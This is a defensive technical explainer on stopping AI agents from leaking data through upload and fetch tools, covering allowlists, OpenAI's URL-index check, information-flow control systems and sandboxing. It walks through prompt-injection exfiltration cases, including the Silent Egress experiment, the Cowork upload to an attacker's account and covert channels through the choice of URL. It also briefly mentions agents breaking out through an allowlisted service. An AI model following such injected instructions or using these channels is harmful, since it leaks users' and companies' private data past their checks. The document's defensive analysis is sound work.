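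Docker's tool checks every redirect target against the same list and rejects a forbidden one before reading any data from it. An upload tool must check the target before sending anything. For `send_file`, it is better to turn redirects off, as OWASP recommends. If the vendor moves its upload service, the assistant reports an error and an administrator changes the configuration. Some vendors redirect uploads to a storage provider, and then the storage host needs its own entry on the allowlist. Approving a host that many companies share creates other problems, however.

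The upload request probably carries a credential, such as a token for the company's account with the vendor. If a redirect leads to another host and the client resends the same headers, that host receives the token. According to Docker's documentation, the standard library drops a few well-known headers, such as Authorization and Cookie, when the domain changes. Many services use custom headers for their keys, and the library can't distinguish the secret ones from the rest, so Docker's tool drops every header that the operator configured. Docker still recommends pairing credentials with an allowlist of the hosts that should receive them.

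### Why a GET request can carry data out

HTTP POST and PUT requests usually have a body, while a GET request asks for a page and normally has none. Docker's fetch tool supports only GET, and its documentation describes it as read-only. That fairly describes what the tool is meant to do to the website, but the tool can still send data out.

A request has to include a URL, and the model can write any data into the URL's path or query. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the URLs visitors request, so a site's owner can read the data in the log. The user may not see the request, because the agent can make it in the background to load an image or preview a link.

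A reviewer can't tell which of an agent's tools can send data by looking at the HTTP method. A page reader that can fetch any web address needs a destination limit as much as `send_file` does, because an assistant that has seen a log's contents can put them in the URL.

### The Silent Egress experiment

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often this kind of leak happens when nothing blocks it. They built a test agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model running on their own machine. The user always asked the agent to summarise a web page. The agent automatically fetched the page and added its text to the model's input, which also held a secret. The page contained an instruction to send that secret to a server the researchers controlled.

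The tests varied where the instruction appeared (the page's title, description, body or link text), whether the page was delivered directly or through redirects, and whether the instruction asked for the secret in one piece or in fragments. Each of the 16 combinations was run 30 times.

The agent contacted the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs (88 per cent). The position of the instruction made little difference, and neither did redirects on the way to the page (213 of 240 runs with redirects, 210 of 240 without). Asking for fragments reduced the number from 238 of 240 runs to 185, apparently because a small model has trouble following longer instructions. The agent never contacted the server in 120 control runs with harmless pages, so the injected text was the cause.

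In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the final answer shown to the user was harmless, typically an ordinary summary. A company that inspects only what its assistant says to users would have missed nearly all of these leaks. The model's size makes little difference, because the tool call and the final answer are separate outputs, and checking the answer can't reveal what data the tool call sent.

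The researchers then tried defences on a single configuration, with 30 runs for each condition:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent attempted a request | Runs in which data left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| System prompt telling the model to ignore instructions from web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
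| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

The prompt helped, but data still left in 20 of 30 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 49 and 81 per cent. The apparent benefit of adding tags to the prompt was three runs, which could easily be chance.

The allowlist blocked the request in all 30 runs, even though the agent attempted it every time. This was predictable, because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker domain that was not on the list, and code that compares two strings correctly gives the same answer every time. They warn that a real attacker might go through a compromised site, an abandoned subdomain or a redirect on a trusted host, none of which they tested.

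Other parts of the experiment deserve much less weight. The "redirect detection" defence also cut leaks to zero, but the configuration had no redirects. The filter blocked bare IP addresses, certain domain endings and a handful of suspicious words in the path, one of which was in the test server's own URL. The paper's abstract recommends analysing redirect chains, and there are good reasons to recheck redirects, but this result doesn't support that recommendation.

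The results for the two content filters are also hard to interpret. Attempts fell to 23 per cent with one filter and to none with the other, although a filter on outgoing requests acts only after the model has made its attempt. The researchers suggest that the model avoided suspicious parameters because it was being monitored, but they don't explain how it could have known about the monitoring.

The leak figures also contain an error. The paper defines Leak@k as the share of runs in which sensitive data appears in at least one of the first k requests. The first three requests include the first one, so Leak@3 can never be lower than Leak@1. But for the runs with fragments, the paper reports a Leak@1 of 0.263 and a Leak@3 of 0.158. At least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else, so both are unreliable, as is the abstract's claim that fragments reduce single-request leakage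 by 73 per cent.

The 88 per cent figure probably doesn't carry over well to agents that companies actually use. The model was small, the system prompt contained little more than the format for tool calls, and the secret was in plain view. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that this setup favours the attacker. They also argue that larger models could be more vulnerable, since they follow instructions better and use tools more reliably, but they didn't test any. The Trajectory Labs test, in which no attack on recent Claude models succeeded, suggests the opposite. *The Framing Gap* (2026) suggests that wording matters a great deal. In one comparison, plain injections never worked, while reworded ones succeeded about a third of the time. The 88 per cent is best read as the behaviour of a weak model with no defences. The case for the allowlist still holds, because it doesn't depend on how often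 the model follows injected instructions.

### OpenAI's exact-URL check

A short allowlist works for an assistant with one vendor, but it would severely limit a general web assistant, whose users expect it to read pages from anywhere. In January 2026 OpenAI described a different check for ChatGPT and gave two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites.

Checking addresses against a list of trusted domains has two problems. The first is that a link can start on a trusted domain and redirect the agent to an attacker's. A tool can largely solve this by checking every redirect as well as the first address. The second problem is harder to solve. The web is so large that a strict list would trigger constant warnings about harmless sites, and people who see too many warnings learn to click through them.

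OpenAI checks the exact URL rather than the site. Its crawler records public web addresses in an index, much as a search engine does, and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before ChatGPT fetches a URL automatically, the software looks for it in this index. If the exact URL is there, the fetch goes ahead. Otherwise, the agent looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

A URL that a crawler found independently of the conversation is very unlikely to contain this user's secrets, but one that the model has just assembled might. The tool therefore doesn't have to judge whether a site is reputable. Even if an attacker's own page is in the index, fetching it at its known address doesn't leak the user's secrets, because the attacker learns only that somebody visited.

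OpenAI says the check is meant to prevent an agent from quietly leaking data through the URL when it fetches something. The check doesn't make the page's content trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, and OpenAI presents it as one of several layers of defense.

In *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger says he reported the underlying problem to OpenAI in early 2023 and found little interest in fixing it. OpenAI added a first safeguard that December, but he later found ways around it, and the macOS and iOS apps didn't have it at all. The stronger version arrived around August 2025. He calls it a significant improvement, though not a complete solution.

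His main reservation is that the choice of URL is itself a message. If an attacker's instructions tell the agent which of several indexed pages to visit, the attacker learns something from the visit. According to Rehberger, OpenAI acknowledges this in the companion paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. A little arithmetic shows the size of the gap. One choice among N known pages conveys at most

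log₂ N bits,

which is about 10 bits for a thousand pages, while a URL that the model writes freely can hold thousands of characters. The check therefore turns a wide channel into a narrow one, which is what Lampson advised for channels that a designer can't close. A narrow channel is still enough for some secrets. Whether a user has a certain illness is one bit.

Rehberger proposes caching each response for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same URL twice in a session. Either would hinder an attacker who has only a few indexed pages. A cap on the number of automatic fetches would probably help more against an attacker with thousands, since it limits the total directly. Finally, he worries that a good safeguard won't protect all of an organisation's products unless the developers of each one use it. The check had already been missing from the mobile and desktop apps.

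Anthropic has a similar rule for its own fetching tool. *Web fetch tool* explains that Claude may not construct URLs and can fetch only those that the user provided or that came from earlier search or fetch results. However, a link in a fetched page comes from that page's author, who may be the attacker. In July 2026 Willison reported that researchers had used such links to extract personal details, and that Anthropic had since stopped the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. OpenAI's index is a better test in this respect because an attacker can't add to it during a conversation.

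Checking whether a URL is in a crawler's index does not work for `send_file`. An upload address for a support case is usually private and may work only once, so no crawler will have seen it and the check would refuse legitimate uploads. More seriously, the check could allow harmful ones. The address of a public file-sharing service may well be in the index, and anyone can upload a private file to it. The data travels in the body of the request, so a familiar URL doesn't limit what the tool sends. The check suits fetching, where the concern is whether the URL contains a secret. An upload contains the company's data by design, so the tool needs to check who will receive it, and only a destination allowlist does that.

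### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI also offers a blunter setting called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presented it in February for organisations with unusual security needs, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only cached pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The setting also turns off agent mode and deep research, ChatGPT's feature for long web investigations. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis, but users can still upload them.

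Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, approved of the design because it stops data from leaving with fixed rules instead of using another AI system to judge each request. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings are not robust against a determined attacker. OpenAI says most people don't need the extra protection, which may well be true of people who never give ChatGPT anything sensitive.

According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and doesn't guarantee that no data can leave. In company workspaces, it doesn't automatically switch off connected apps or MCP tools either, so an administrator has to decide which of them stay available. OpenAI advises against enabling an action that writes data, even in a trusted app, unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't be able to see the result. `send_file`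 is such an action, and the administrator can't tell from the host name uploads.vendor.example who can open a file once it has arrived.

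## Can data leak when both the file and the destination are approved?

Yes, data can still leak, because a host name identifies a server, not the people who can open a file stored there. The vendor in the running example probably uses uploads.vendor.example for all its customers, who may include a competitor or a criminal with a trial account. An upload to one of their support cases goes to the same host and port as an upload to the company's own case, with the same valid certificate, so it passes every step of the destination check. If the file is an ordinary log from /srv/app/logs, the file allowlist permits it too, and a stranger can receive the log even though both allowlists work correctly.

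### How a request selects the recipient

On a service with many customers, the host name is only the first part of the delivery address. The rest can be in several places:

| Part of the request | Example | What it can select |
|---|---|---|
| Subdomain | A customer's name before the vendor's domain | That customer's area of the service |
| Path | /cases/4711 | One support case |
| Query or header | An account or project number | One account |
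| Credential | An API key or access token | The account that owns the key |

A key can determine who receives a file, which is easy to overlook because people think of a key as proof of who is sending. Many upload services have no separate field for the account and store the file in the key owner's account, so whoever supplies the key also chooses the recipient. If the model can set the key, text it has read can determine which key it uses. The risk is greatest with public storage providers, because anyone can open an account within minutes and the host name is much the same for every account.

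### Anthropic's approved domain

This happened to Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work. In January, Willison (2026) credited the discovery to the security company PromptArmor, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* later described the failure and the fix.

Cowork ran in a virtual machine that could access only the folder the user had selected and connect only to approved hosts. One of these was api.anthropic.com, which Cowork needs to work. But that host also accepts file uploads from any customer with an API key. A malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload the other files there to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that controlled outgoing traffic let the upload through because the host name was on its list.

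Anthropic kept the host on the list and changed what the proxy checks. A proxy inside the virtual machine now intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that machine, so requests with anyone else's key are rejected. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from another address. Anthropic put this check inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's.

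Anthropic concludes that an allowlist entry is better understood as a "capability grant" than as a destination filter, because it lets the agent use every function of the approved host. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they used an allowlisted service as their way out, according to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), so each entry also lets the agent reach whatever the approved service can reach.

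Before approving uploads.vendor.example, the company should therefore find out what else the host does. A support service may let a caller forward a case by email, create a public link to an attachment or invite an outsider to a case. Any of these could give others access to a log that was uploaded correctly.

### Fixing the account as well as the host

A tool that takes a case number instead of a URL already fixes the host, and it can fix the account too. Such a tool, `send_log(name, case_id)`, would work like this:

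1. An administrator stores the vendor's host, the company's account and an upload credential in the tool's configuration, where the model can't read or change them.
2. The model supplies the name of a log and a case number.
3. The tool checks that the case number contains only digits. It then asks the vendor, using the company's credential, whether the case is open and belongs to the company.
4. The tool builds the URL from its own host and path, adds its own credential and sends the file.

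The caller can't supply a header, a key or a path, because the schema has no field for them. Without the digit check, a text field placed in a URL could change the path. Step 3 may duplicate one of the vendor's own checks, but the company can't see the vendor's code. It can open a second test account and use the first account's credential to try an upload to the second account's case, which the vendor should refuse.

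The credential should allow uploads and, if step 3 needs it, checking the status of the company's own cases. It shouldn't allow downloading attachments, sharing them or managing users. With these limits, someone who steals the credential could add unwanted files to a case but couldn't read the logs already there.

Some vendors issue a temporary upload URL for each case, with the credential inside it. That URL alone determines who receives the data. A user might paste it into the conversation, or the assistant might find it in an email that a stranger could have written. It's safer for the tool to request the URL from the vendor's service with the company's credential and upload to it without showing the URL to the model.

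These protections fail if the assistant has another route to the same host. A general HTTP client with uploads.vendor.example on its allowlist lets the model write the path and the key. The company should remove the host from that client's allowlist or block every operation except the one the client needs. GitLab gives similar advice for package proxies, where a client that only downloads software doesn't need the administrative functions.

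It is harder to restrict the tool to one account when the user legitimately needs several. A consultancy may open support cases for 30 clients, each with its own account at the vendor. The tool can hold all 30 credentials and let the model choose a client by name, so data can't go to a stranger's account. However, the model could still send one client's log to another client's case, even though both the file and the account are approved.

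### Rules for combinations of data and destination

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) describes a similar mismatch. A tool is allowed to send invoices to an approved text-recognition service, but hidden code in the tool adds a salary sheet to the request. The service is cleared for finance data but not salaries, and a check on the destination alone would miss the leak because the service is approved. The paper proposes requiring clearance for every item that influences a request.

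A data-flow rule does this by considering where data came from and where it is going. Dorothy Denning gave the idea its standard mathematical form in 1976, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Each piece of data has a label, and the labels have an order, written ⊑, from less to more restrictive. When a program combines data x and y, the result gets the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both:

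L(x combined with y) = L(x) ⊔ L(y)

The program may send data to a destination d only if

L(data) ⊑ C(d),

where C(d) is the destination's clearance.

The simplest labels are levels such as "public" and "secret". Another kind lists the people who may read the data, and *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind for agents. When an agent combines two pieces of data, only the people on both lists may read the result. The tool may send the result only if everyone who can read the destination is among those people.

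Suppose the company lets the vendor, its operations team and its customer-service team read the application logs. Only operations may read configuration files, and only customer service may read customer records. The rule gives these results:

| Data in the message | Permitted readers | To the vendor | To operations | To customer service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Vendor, operations, customer service | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
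| Configuration files | Operations | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Customer records | Customer service | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Logs and configuration | Operations | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Logs and customer records | Customer service | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Configuration and customer records | Nobody | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Separate allowlists for the three sources and three destinations would permit all nine pairs, while this table permits five. Checking pairs doesn't help an assistant with one log directory and one vendor, because there is only one pair. It starts to help when somebody adds a second source or destination.

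The last row of the table is strict because a message can contain both a database password and a customer's address. Neither team should receive that whole message, so someone has to split it.

Labels also follow data when it is copied into another file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a harmless status report to an approved site, then copies a sensitive inventory over the report and runs the same upload command again. The path and destination are the same both times, but the second upload is blocked because copying gave the report the inventory's label. An allowlist doesn't track the copy, so it would permit both uploads.

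Somebody has to assign the first labels, and in *Kairos* this is done in the policy, which gives a sensitivity level to each location or party whose data is sensitive and a clearance to each party. Labelling by location is practical because a company can mark a directory once instead of classifying every file. But like a directory allowlist, it misses customer records that the application has written into a log.

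A system with strict labels also needs a way to relax them. A customer record keeps its restrictive label even after a script removes every name, although the company might be happy to share that version. Security researchers call deliberately relaxing a label "declassification". The export script that prepares logs for the vendor is one place to do it, because developers can review the script once and it behaves the same way each time.

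### Labels and language models

It is fairly easy to follow a value from one variable to the next in ordinary software. This is harder with a language model because anything in its input may influence anything in its output. The cautious approach is to give every output the combined label of everything the model has read. Under that rule, once the assistant had read a customer record, it could not send the vendor anything, not even a log it had read earlier.

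CaMeL and FIDES avoid this by keeping some data from the planning model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which uses two models (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a Python program to carry it out, but never receives the untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data but has no tools. An execution layer runs the program, records which values each new value depends on, and checks the policy before every tool call.

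Suppose a user asks the support assistant to send the checkout log to the vendor with a summary of the customer's complaint. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the ticket, has the quarantined model summarise it, and uploads the log and the summary. Text planted in the ticket could distort the summary but couldn't add a second upload, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the ticket. The execution layer also records that the summary came from the ticket. If the ticket is labelled as a customer record, the layer blocks the upload the user asked for, even if there was no attack.

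FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, uses a planning model that works step by step. Every message, tool result and argument has a confidentiality label and an integrity label, which shows whether the data came from a trusted source. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation's label more restrictive, FIDES can store the data in a variable and show the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a quarantined model answer a question about the contents in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy can treat it more leniently than free text.

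The policy engine's two main rules are that tool calls with important consequences must come from trusted data and that messages may go only to people with permission to read their contents. The second rule doesn't stop an attacker from influencing a call, but it limits the damage by keeping the data from unauthorised readers.

### AgentDojo results and lost tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments, plus prompt injections that try to misuse the agent's tools. Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on it with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policy checks fell for 152 injections, after they removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the checks on, none succeeded against either the ordinary agent or FIDES. The checks had a high price, as the shares of tasks completed without any attack show:

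| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks on | FIDES, checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

FIDES thus recovers about 8 of the 42 percentage points that an ordinary agent loses to the checks. Part of the remaining loss comes from the planner's trouble with variables. The paper's introduction gives the loss from hiding data, with policy checks off, as 6.3 per cent, but its results show a drop of 23.7 points. With a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks instead of 41.

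The researchers used knowledge of the attacks to get the perfect security result. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use. It could mark everything from outside as untrusted, which would be safer but would probably block more tasks.

The travel figures suggest that confidentiality rules may reduce task completion less than these averages imply. Many travel tools could run after the agent had read untrusted data, as long as they sent nothing to an unauthorised reader, and the ordinary agent completed just as many tasks with the checks on. Many of the failed banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which conflicts with the rule on trusted data. A log uploader could apply only the confidentiality rule, but an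 attacker could then still choose which permitted log it sends.

CaMeL shows a similar trade-off. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times with each of two newer models. It completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other when policy checks were off, but 18 with each when they were on.

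With the policy checks on, CaMeL resisted all 588 attacked runs that finished, and with them off, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. Separating planning from untrusted data therefore provided most of the protection in this test. The checks stopped only the last few attacks, which makes the near-halving of completed tasks look worse. However, the attacks were a fixed set, and in two thirds of the pairings the user's task never called for the tools that the attack needed. An attacker who could study the system would concentrate on the remaining third.

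Garby and colleagues built a competing agent whose plan can make an explicit exception for certain untrusted data before the agent reads it. It completed 36 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2, and 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. Both succeeded when the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified. A rule about the origin of data can't resolve that case, because the user's task was to follow the file's instructions.

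Even with a perfect model, policy checks would probably block some tasks, because those tasks need a data flow that the policy exists to forbid. Sending the vendor a summary of the customer's complaint is one example. Either the user has to drop the summary, the company has to approve the vendor to receive complaints, or someone has to approve an exception.

### Gaps in tracking

FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an outsider can infer from the agent's decisions. If the agent opens a vendor case only when a customer has a certain illness, the existence of the case reveals the illness even if the upload contains no medical record. Costa and colleagues accept this limit because a rule against all such inferences would forbid almost any visible action after the agent has read something private. OpenAI's check of known URLs has the same kind of gap, because the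 choice of page can carry a message.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tried to measure this weakness. FIDES detected 17 of 40 scenarios where information travelled through the agent's decisions, and raised 94 false alarms in 140 scenarios where nothing leaked. The paper's own system, NeuroTaint, detected 37 of the 40 and raised one false alarm. These figures come from the developers of a rival system, and FIDES never claimed to cover such flows. The false alarms still matter to anyone who would have to handle them.

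Labels can also get lost when one system passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection doesn't carry over when one agent's output becomes another agent's instructions. Their fix sends untrusted data through a separate channel that keeps its origin attached. Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's own tracking, and argue for software whose tracking rules a computer has proved correct. A company that adds a second agent or a shared memory should check that labels survive the transfer.

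The extra model calls increase costs. In a test on agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a CaMeL-style design added 1.88 times the tokens of an unprotected agent. A FIDES-style design added 29.6 times as many because it resent the full history to the planner at every step.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

A company that can't label its data can use a coarser rule. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, lets an agent have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrusted input, it can access sensitive systems or private data, or it changes things or communicates externally. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval.

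Meta's rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers changes such as deleting a file, which can do harm without sending anything. The support assistant has all three properties, so the rule would require approval for its uploads. The company could also split the work between two sessions. The first would read tickets but have no ability to upload. The second would start fresh, take a case number from the user and upload a log without reading it. This works only if no text from the first session reaches the second.

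A reviewer can apply the rule to a list of tools in a few minutes, but the rule treats all private data and all recipients alike. It would restrict an assistant that can only send one harmless log directory to one fixed account as much as an assistant that can read the whole disk and send data anywhere on the internet. Like the trifecta, it also doesn't cover mistakes. An agent that reads no untrusted text can still send the wrong client's log, and a data-flow rule would stop that upload.

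### Tether and SecureClaw

Tether, from Google DeepMind, applies data-flow rules to agents that run shell commands. It runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, records the command's requests to the operating system and holds its network traffic at a proxy. Tether checks this behavior rather than the command's text because a command can start a script whose name doesn't show which files the script reads. If the policy permits everything Tether observed, Tether keeps the changes and forwards the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

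Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two collections of coding and administration tasks. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions, or 4.7 per cent. On the same sessions, Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6 per cent of the attacks and stopped 9.7 per cent of the harmless sessions. When the researchers gave auto mode Tether's policy in writing, it stopped only 3.5 per cent of the harmless sessions but caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2 per cent).

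Most of Tether's false alarms were about unrequested changes to protected files, which some administrators would want to know about anyway. Another 17 came from commands, such as a search through the whole disk, that opened a secret file. Tether treated the agent as having learned the file's contents.

The scope of the tests excluded background processes and databases, whose data flows Tether can't yet follow, though it can block them altogether. The researchers judged that, of the sessions outside the main test, 28 per cent in one collection and 22 per cent in the other required an understanding of content, which no rule of this type provides. The prototype decrypts HTTPS only for the simulated services in its tests, so a company would have to add decryption for real services before Tether could inspect real uploads.

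*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a system closer to the redesigned `send_log`. When a tool reads protected data, a trusted gateway stores the data with a list of destinations that may receive it, and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. To send the data, the agent proposes a complete request, and a policy engine approves that exact request. Only a separate executor can retrieve the data and contact the outside service, and it rejects the request if any part of it, including the recipient, has changed since approval.

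This is a capability in Hardy's sense that also specifies the destination. On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-4o mini, SecureClaw let through 0.64 per cent of attacks and completed 60.8 per cent of ordinary tasks. An unprotected agent let through 31.48 per cent of attacks and completed 70.1 per cent of the tasks. The drop in task completion is smaller than FIDES's, although the models and policies differ too much for a direct comparison. The summaries deliberately let some information reach the agent. For a log uploader, a summary would usually need only the file's name, date and size.

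### What content inspection catches

A label records where a file came from, so it can't show that a developer accidentally wrote a password to a log. Finding the password requires content inspection, which scans outbound data for patterns that suggest secrets or personal details, usually by searching for known formats and random-looking text.

The test for randomness measures entropy, which is low when a few characters make up most of a string and high when many different characters appear about equally often. If pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by character i, the measured entropy in bits per character is

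H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A string of n characters can contain at most n different ones, so its Shannon entropy H can't exceed log₂ n bits per character. Since log₂ 16 is 4, a scanner that flags values above 4 bits can't flag any value of 16 characters or fewer, which includes many passwords.

| Secret | Highest possible entropy | Flagged above 4 bits? |
|---|---|---|
| 12-character password | 3.58 bits | Never |
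| 16-character token | 4.00 bits | Never |
| 20-character random key, 64 possible symbols | 4.32 bits | Sometimes |
| 40-character random key, 64 possible symbols | 5.32 bits | Almost always |
| Hexadecimal key of any length | 4.00 bits | Never |

The 20-character key is a borderline case because random strings repeat some characters by chance, which lowers their average entropy to about 4.04 bits per character, just above the threshold. Hexadecimal keys go undetected because hexadecimal has only 16 symbols, which limits entropy to 4 bits per character however long the key is.

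Lowering the threshold for hexadecimal text to 3 bits would catch most long keys, since a random 32-character key averages about 3.6 bits. But application logs are full of request numbers and checksums, which often have the same form. The scanner can't distinguish a secret from a request number by entropy, because both are random. Unless someone wrote exceptions for the harmless strings, the company would soon turn the scanner off.

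Searching for known formats is more dependable. Private keys commonly begin with a standard header line, and several cloud providers start their access keys with fixed letters. Payment card numbers include a check digit, but one in ten random order numbers of the same length will also pass that check, so the scanner should check the issuer's prefix too.

The company can also search for secrets it already knows. A scanner that has fingerprints of the passwords and keys currently in use can find a 12-character database password that no entropy test would flag. The fingerprints need as much protection as the secrets, because someone who obtains them can use them to check guesses at short passwords.

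Content inspection works best against accidental leaks, where the secret appears in its original form. An attacker who controls a message's text can hide a secret from pattern matching by translating, re-encoding or splitting it, so a clean scan of that message is not evidence that it is harmless. This is less of a risk with `send_file`, which sends the file's bytes unchanged, although the tool has to decompress a .log.gz file before scanning it.

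When the scanner finds a secret, the tool should refuse the upload and report the file, the line number and the type of secret. It shouldn't quote the match, because the error message goes into the model's input. Quoting a password would expose it to an agent that had only handled the file's name.

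## Should the limits be enforced in the tool or outside it?

`send_file` needs limits both in its own code and outside it. The tool's code has the most information about an upload, but if that code is faulty or malicious, only the outside checks still apply. Outside the tool, the harness can apply permission rules to each call, and a sandbox with an egress proxy can limit the running process.

| Place | Information available | What it covers | What the company has to trust |
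|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's own code | The file's real path and contents, the case and the account | Calls to this tool | The tool's author and the libraries the tool uses |
| The harness's permission rules | The tool's name and the arguments the model wrote | Every tool the harness runs | The harness, and the tool to do what its arguments suggest |
| A sandbox with an egress proxy | Each file the process opens, the host it contacts and the amount of data; the whole request if the proxy decrypts it | Everything inside the sandbox, including programs the tool starts | The operating system or virtual machine, the proxy and whoever configures them |

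A permission rule can refuse a call whose path lies outside /srv/app/logs, but it checks the text the model wrote before the tool opens anything. If the tool then follows a bad link or sends a second copy to the tool's author, the rule can't stop it. Anthropic's documentation for shell commands in Claude Code explains that permission rules are checked before a command runs, while the operating system enforces the sandbox on the running process. The sandbox's limits therefore hold even if a permitted command does more than its name suggests.

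### How Claude Code's sandbox works

Suppose Claude runs a shell script that uploads a log:

1. Claude Code compares the command with its permission rules. In "auto-allow" mode, most commands then run without a prompt because the sandbox limits what they can do.
2. Claude Code starts the command inside a sandbox, using a program called bubblewrap on Linux and Apple's built-in Seatbelt framework on macOS. Any program the command starts is inside the sandbox too.
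3. When the command opens a file, the operating system applies the file rules. By default, the command can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and directories the user has added.
4. The command has no direct route to the network. It can reach only a proxy that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox.
5. The proxy compares the host name with a destination allowlist, which starts empty. Depending on the settings, Claude Code may ask the user about an unlisted host or refuse it outright.
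6. The proxy looks up the address of an allowed host itself. It refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, such as the cloud metadata service, and passes other traffic on without decrypting it.

The sandbox's main drawback is that some programs don't work properly in it. Most database drivers and plain SSH ignore the proxy settings, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. Docker's command-line tool doesn't work in the sandbox at all. Users can exclude such programs from the sandbox, but the excluded programs then run with the user's full access.

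The default file rules restrict writing much more than reading. A sandboxed command can read almost every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials. To protect the database password in the running example, an administrator has to deny read access to /srv/app and allow it again for /srv/app/logs.

Other defaults also favour convenience. The sandbox is off by default. If a program it requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox, unless the setting `failIfUnavailable` makes it exit. When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and if an existing rule allows the command, the retry runs without a prompt. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents these retries. A company that relies on the sandbox to prevent leaks needs to change both settings.

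The company also has to keep the agent from changing the policy. Claude Code denies sandboxed commands write access to its settings files. But Claude Code merges lists from several settings files, so a developer can still add hosts to the company's allowlist unless the administrator has set `allowManagedDomainsOnly`.

### Why file and network limits need each other

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, a compromised agent can send out files such as SSH keys. It can also escape the sandbox and gain network access if there are no file limits. For example, it could change a startup file that another program later runs outside the sandbox. Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits and keep the network limits, but Anthropic advises this only for work that users trust not to widen its own access.

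To prevent leaks, limits on reading files matter at least as much as limits on writing files, which Anthropic's argument mainly addresses. With Claude Code's default read access, a single badly chosen host on the allowlist exposes nearly every file on the computer. Letting commands read only the log directory would limit that exposure to logs.

Anthropic also reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent in its internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many leaks the sandbox prevented, since a harness that approved every command would eliminate prompts entirely. Fewer prompts could still improve safety indirectly if users read the remaining ones more carefully.

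### When `send_file` is an MCP server

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude's file tools, its web-fetching tool and local MCP servers run outside it, and Anthropic warns that these servers run "with your full access".

If `send_file` is a local MCP server, the sandbox doesn't restrict it. An administrator could deny shell commands access to /srv/app/config and let them contact only uploads.vendor.example, yet `send_file` could still read the database password and send it to any internet host. Claude Code's permission rules would still control whether each call may run, but wouldn't limit what the server does once it has started.

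The sandbox runtime, the open-source package that Claude Code's sandbox uses, can close this gap in two ways. It can enclose the whole Claude Code process, including MCP servers. Anthropic's comparison of sandboxing approaches lists this as a low-effort option, though it doesn't recommend any particular approach. The runtime can also enclose a single program, and Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, an older version of the documentation, gives an MCP server as an example.

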